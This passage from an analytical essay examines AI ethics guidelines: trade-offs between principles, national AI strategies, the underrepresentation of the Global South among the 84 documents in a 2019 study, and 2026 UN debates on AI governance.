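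The House of Lords report on AI, one of the 84 documents, states that no system with a substantial impact on a person's life is acceptable unless it can fully explain its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues reply that some systems diagnose illnesses more accurately than doctors but may be unable to give such an explanation, so the rule could lead to deaths. They distinguish strict trade-offs, where society has to choose and should involve the public, from practical conflicts that better technology or regulation might remove. When a conflict is practical, people can use the technology now despite the conflict, or wait for research to reduce it.

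For the bank, this approach would at least make the dispute explicit. The two definitions of fairness are a strict trade-off, so someone with the authority to choose between them must do so and give reasons. The conflict between testing for bias and protecting privacy may be only a practical one, which could be resolved if, for example, an independent body held the data on ethnicity and ran the tests. This approach is more useful than declaring a consensus or dismissing it, but it doesn't settle the political question of who decides.

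Since 2019 many organisations have tried to turn principles into practice. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) analysed the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which contained 938 entries in July 2025, including software, checklists and training courses. Transparency had the most tools, followed by fairness and robustness, while explainability, security and environmental sustainability had few. Mittelstadt had complained of a shortage of proven methods. Many tools now exist, but their number does not show that any of them work.

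### National strategies as a test

If shared principles are a good starting point, governments that adopt the same ones should come to agree on more specific commitments. Faveri and Bhasin provide some evidence on this in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, released in August 2026. They searched for AI strategies in 205 countries and territories and found that 95 had one. After excluding strategies that were not public or not in English, they analysed 74 national strategies, published from 2017 to 2025, and three regional ones, from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries.

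They read the strategies to build a list of broad and specific codes for goals, approaches and principles. They then reread each strategy, copied out the text that supported each code, and recorded whether each code was present.

| Element | National strategies (of 74) |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
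| Public consultation | fewer than 30 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |

Respect for human dignity appeared in fewer than 35 strategies, as did diversity and inclusion. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that governments have adopted similar ethical language without making the commitments that would give it substance. They warn of "ethics washing", which means using ethical language to hide how little is being done.

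The breadth of the headings probably accounts for some of the gap, as in the 2019 study, so this supports Mittelstadt less than it first appears to. "Ethical AI use" is a broad code with ten specific codes under it, including privacy, transparency, dignity and inclusion. The low figure for human rights covers only strategies that make rights a goal, and a separate code covers those that uphold rights as a principle. Because the codes record only whether a subject appears, this study is better evidence of different priorities than of conflicting meanings.

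Faveri and Bhasin's study does not firmly establish that countries are becoming more alike. They report that convergence accelerated after 2020, but they compared the total number of codes for each year, and the number of strategies per year ranged from three to 18. They acknowledge this problem, but decided against using percentages because some years had so few strategies.

The regional comparison is more relevant to the dispute. National strategies in the African Union closely matched the regional strategy on goals, approaches and principles, perhaps because governments with less capacity used it as a template. Nordic-Baltic governments shared broad ethical values with their regional strategy but often chose different goals and measures. Faveri and Bhasin think the Nordic-Baltic strategy works more as a declaration of values than as a plan. Three regions are too few to separate the effect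 of a strategy's wording from the regions' other differences. Still, the contrast fits a limited defence of principles: a shared document can help governments coordinate if it also contains concrete proposals, but agreement on values alone leaves most choices open.

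## Whose views are missing, and would they change the result?

In 2019, no country in Africa or South America had a document of its own among the 84, and neither did China. Many African governments now have AI strategies that closely match a regional one. The table gives the locations in the journal version.

| Location of issuer | Documents |
|---|---|
| United States | 21 |
| European Union | 19 |
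| International | 16 |
| United Kingdom | 13 |
| Japan | 4 |
| Australia, Canada, Iceland, India, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | 1 each |
| None given | 3 |

The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom account for 53 of the 84 documents, or 63%. Only one, India's, comes from the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Latin America, Asia and Oceania). Other countries in the Global South may have contributed to the international documents, such as UNESCO's report on robot ethics, but nobody can separate their views from those of the other countries involved.

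The EU's 19 documents include 13 from member states and six that the article credits to EU institutions, a label that is too generous for three of them. One is the Council of Europe's charter on the use of AI in courts. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and its members at the time included Russia and Turkey. Another document comes from a Green working group, and the third from the non-profit project AI4People.

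Jobin and colleagues concluded that richer countries were shaping the debate more than others. They called this a power imbalance and worried that it would lead to the neglect of local knowledge, cultural pluralism and global fairness. They named Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia as examples of underrepresented regions, but did not mention China, which also had no documents in the study.

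In an interview for Science|Business' *Who should write the rules for AI?* (2019), Jobin said that "the global south is missing in the landscape". She feared that regions without published principles might be ignored once regulations and treaties appeared. "We cannot just ask everyone to take it once it's all decided," she added. She suggested the University of Montreal's long public consultation as a model for a more open process. (The article gives the American total as 20, as the preprint did, and counts British bodies within the EU's 19.)

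The Igarapé Institute's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Efforts In the Global South* (2024), a bulletin from a Brazilian think tank, similarly argues that rich countries set the rules for everyone because they moved first, and that those rules are unlikely to suit developing countries. The institute wants developing countries to publish their own policies faster.

### Too few documents, or too narrow a search?

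The gap may exist because organisations in the missing countries had published few guidelines by April 2019, or because Jobin and colleagues failed to find those that existed.

The study's rules made guidelines from some regions much harder to find. The researchers searched in English and accepted documents in only five languages. This excluded anything published solely in Spanish, Portuguese or Chinese, so most Latin American and Chinese guidelines could not have qualified unless they were translated. The sample does include a Japanese government report in an "unofficial translation". The language rule explains less about Africa, where many governments work in English or French, which the study accepted.

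The end date also excluded the Beijing AI Principles, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2019, just after the researchers stopped collecting. Hagendorff finished later and included them. But timing cannot be the whole explanation for the missing Chinese documents, because the 84 also leave out a 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standards that Corrêa and colleagues mention.

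AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020), a larger collection, offers a partial check. It lists about 170 guidelines, and the Berlin non-profit invited the public to submit more. Its only African entry is a South African series of guides from 2020, and its only Indian entry is the NITI Aayog paper already in the 2019 sample. It has nothing from Latin America. In their evaluation of the inventory, *In the realm of paper tigers*, Haas and Gießler (2020) reported that most of the guidelines came from wealthy OECD countries.

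This suggests that African and Latin American organisations had published little, but a collection also depends heavily on who compiles it. AlgorithmWatch lists 17 German entries, while the 2019 sample has three German documents. One of the 17 is a 2017 paper by the federation of German consumer organisations on algorithmic decisions. The 2019 study did not include it, although it appears to meet all the study's rules for inclusion and the authors read German. If their search could miss this paper, it could easily have missed African or Latin American ones too.

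Corrêa and colleagues were in a better position to find Latin American documents. Most of the team worked at a university in southern Brazil, and they read Portuguese and Spanish as well as English, French and German. Their 200 documents came from 37 countries on six continents, while the 2019 sample covered 17 countries. Even so, they found that countries that develop AI had issued more documents than countries that mainly use it. Their sample isn't an independent check, though. They took much of it from AlgorithmWatch's inventory, and the search terms they list are all in English. They also collected documents from after 2019, so their totals cannot show how many existed when the earlier study ended. (They wrongly name China and Mexico among the leading issuers in the 2019 sample. Neither has a document in it.)

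The most likely reason for the missing guidelines differs by region. Africa probably had few to find, since texts in English or French could have qualified and the later inventory lists no African guidelines from before 2020. For China, the language rule and the end date probably explain most of the gap. Latin America is harder to judge, because the language rule would have excluded its documents, but AlgorithmWatch found none either.

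### How many documents would change the count?

The missing documents could have changed the result for privacy, one of the five leading principles, which appeared in 47 of the 84 guidelines. If the researchers had found ten more guidelines and none had mentioned privacy, it would have appeared in exactly half of the sample (47 of 94) instead of more than half.

The other four principles are much less sensitive to missing documents. Removing non-maleficence or responsibility from the list would have taken 36 new documents that all left it out. Removing justice would have taken 52, and transparency 62. These are extreme assumptions, since most guidelines anywhere mention at least some of these principles.

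Adding a principle could have been easier, because three more documents that all mentioned beneficence would have put it in more than half of the total. Solidarity would have needed 73 more. A wider search could therefore easily have produced four or six principles instead of five, but only an enormous one could have moved solidarity from the bottom of the list to the top group.

However, this calculation keeps the study's eleven categories. The researchers built these partly from what they read, so different documents might have led them to add a twelfth. The calculation also can't show a change in what people mean by a word.

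### Do people elsewhere want the same principles?

Guidelines record what organisations want, so in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested what users want. They recruited 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia for a discrete choice experiment. In this method, participants choose between versions of a product that differ in several features, and the researchers infer from their choices how much each feature matters. Participants cannot rate everything as very important, as they can in an ordinary survey.

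The products were AI systems for medicine, finance and education, and the features were the eleven principles from the 2019 study. Across the whole sample, people cared most about privacy, justice and fairness, and transparency, and least about sustainability and solidarity. This is close to the order in the guidelines, except that privacy ranked fifth there.

Preferences also varied considerably by country and by type of product, and Carroll and colleagues conclude that a single global framework may not suit everyone. The participants fell into four groups with different priorities. The largest group, with 47% of participants, had no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. Carroll and colleagues call this group "ethically disengaged" and think its members would rather leave the matter to regulators.

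The experiment is useful because it includes China, but it includes no country from Africa or Latin America. It also offered people only the eleven existing principles, so it could not show whether any were missing.

For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts from ten countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Mexico and Jamaica, for 45 to 60 minutes each. They asked them to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy in their own cultural context, then asked which other values mattered.

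The experts kept the five values but often explained them differently. They described privacy as something that families and communities share, and one complained that privacy laws recognise only the individual. Transparency meant being able to question a system and trust the people behind it. For example, farmers became reluctant to share their data when nobody could explain how an AI tool predicted rain. Fairness meant having access to AI and helping to design it, and the experts saw bias as a question of whose knowledge counts. They also added the values of respect, community and collective well-being.

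Much of this would fit under the 2019 headings. The codes for justice already include access and inclusion, and some of the 84 documents link transparency to trust. Collective well-being is close to "common good", a code under beneficence, and community is close to "cohesion", a code under solidarity. A coder could have filed the new values under these headings without noticing that they were new.

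Collective privacy is the clearest exception, because the 2019 study's codes for privacy cover only privacy itself and personal or private information. The difference could affect what an organisation has to do. For example, a bank might ask a loan applicant for permission to read their payment history, which also shows the relatives they support. The applicant's permission is enough if privacy belongs to the individual, but the bank may need to ask the relatives too if it belongs to the family.

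Oguine and colleagues' study is too small to show how common these views are. They chose the experts partly for convenience, and by asking for definitions "based on your cultural context" they invited answers that stressed culture. At least one country label is also unreliable, because they list a participant under Bangladesh but quote the same person referring to Māori culture as "us". They also credit the 2019 study with showing that fairness metrics mostly encode Western liberal assumptions, but that study did not examine fairness metrics.

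One could reply that cultural difference is overstated because people disagree just as much within cultures. The 84 documents came mostly from Europe and North America, yet they differed on whether transparency means publishing source code and whether privacy is a right or a value. The experts' demands don't sound foreign either. The Kenyan participant wanted consent and control over data, which many European regulators would support. The users whom Carroll and colleagues surveyed also put familiar principles first, although part of the sample came from China.

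This reply is fairly convincing about the list of principles, since nothing in either study suggests that people outside the West reject fairness or transparency. But the ranking from the choice experiment pools all four countries, so it doesn't show whether Chinese and German users share the same top three. The reply is also less convincing about laws and products. Lawmakers have to specify who must give consent, and people who agree that privacy matters can still disagree about that.

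### What governments asked for in 2026

By 2026 many of the missing governments had joined the debate. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 statements at the UN General Assembly in September mentioned AI, while only five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects some of the requests. Barbados said that every state should have the chance to shape the rules, and South Africa wanted Africa to have a stake in them. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of the Congo supported a fund to help countries build their own capacity, and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt.

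The countries disagreed about how strict the rules should be. Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, while Argentina promised to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents and not to regulate in advance. Nigeria rejected what it called "paranoia" about the technology. Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow the most advanced AI, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". India defended each country's right to develop its own models and decide how to use them.

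In these excerpts, the governments ask mainly for influence and access, and none proposes a new list of ethical principles. The 2019 study counts access under justice and fairness, so a higher total for justice would not have shown how important access is to these governments. The study has no heading for a country's right to help write the rules.

Governments had already discussed these demands in July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The General Assembly had created this annual meeting by consensus in 2025 and opened it to every member state. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* quotes one of the two co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador, describing many states as "eager to finally have a say".

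The Dialogue at least settled that a universal forum would exist and meet again. The co-chairs also identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

- AI can support development if countries weigh its benefits against its risks and build the capacity to use it
- unequal access to computing power, data and skills still determines who benefits
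- AI should respect human rights throughout its life cycle, and children need particular protection
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone

Agreement on human rights was weaker than this list implies. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) notes that the statement by the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The omission does not show that the group rejects them, and countries did not divide simply between the West and everyone else. Japan did not mention human rights either, while Uruguay, Australia and the EU wanted AI grounded in human rights law. *Dialogue as Governance* describes access to technology as a more promising basis for commitments, because it came up repeatedly and fits the UN's development work.

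Civil society groups from the Global South called for publicly owned computing power and an end to corporate impunity in the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (Association for Progressive Communications, 2026). They also wanted to apply a principle from climate negotiations, that all countries share a responsibility but richer ones carry more of it. None of these demands appears among the four areas of convergence, although the co-chairs did call for sustained investment.

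The Dialogue did not settle what the shared rules should be or who would pay for the computing power and training. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants called for moving from abstract ethics to concrete implementation, which Jobin, Ienca and Vayena had recommended seven years earlier. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country gives the forum its legitimacy but makes agreement on substance harder. The next co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, are supposed to work towards common understandings at the second meeting in New York in May 2027. They face opposition from the United States, whose representative told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance".
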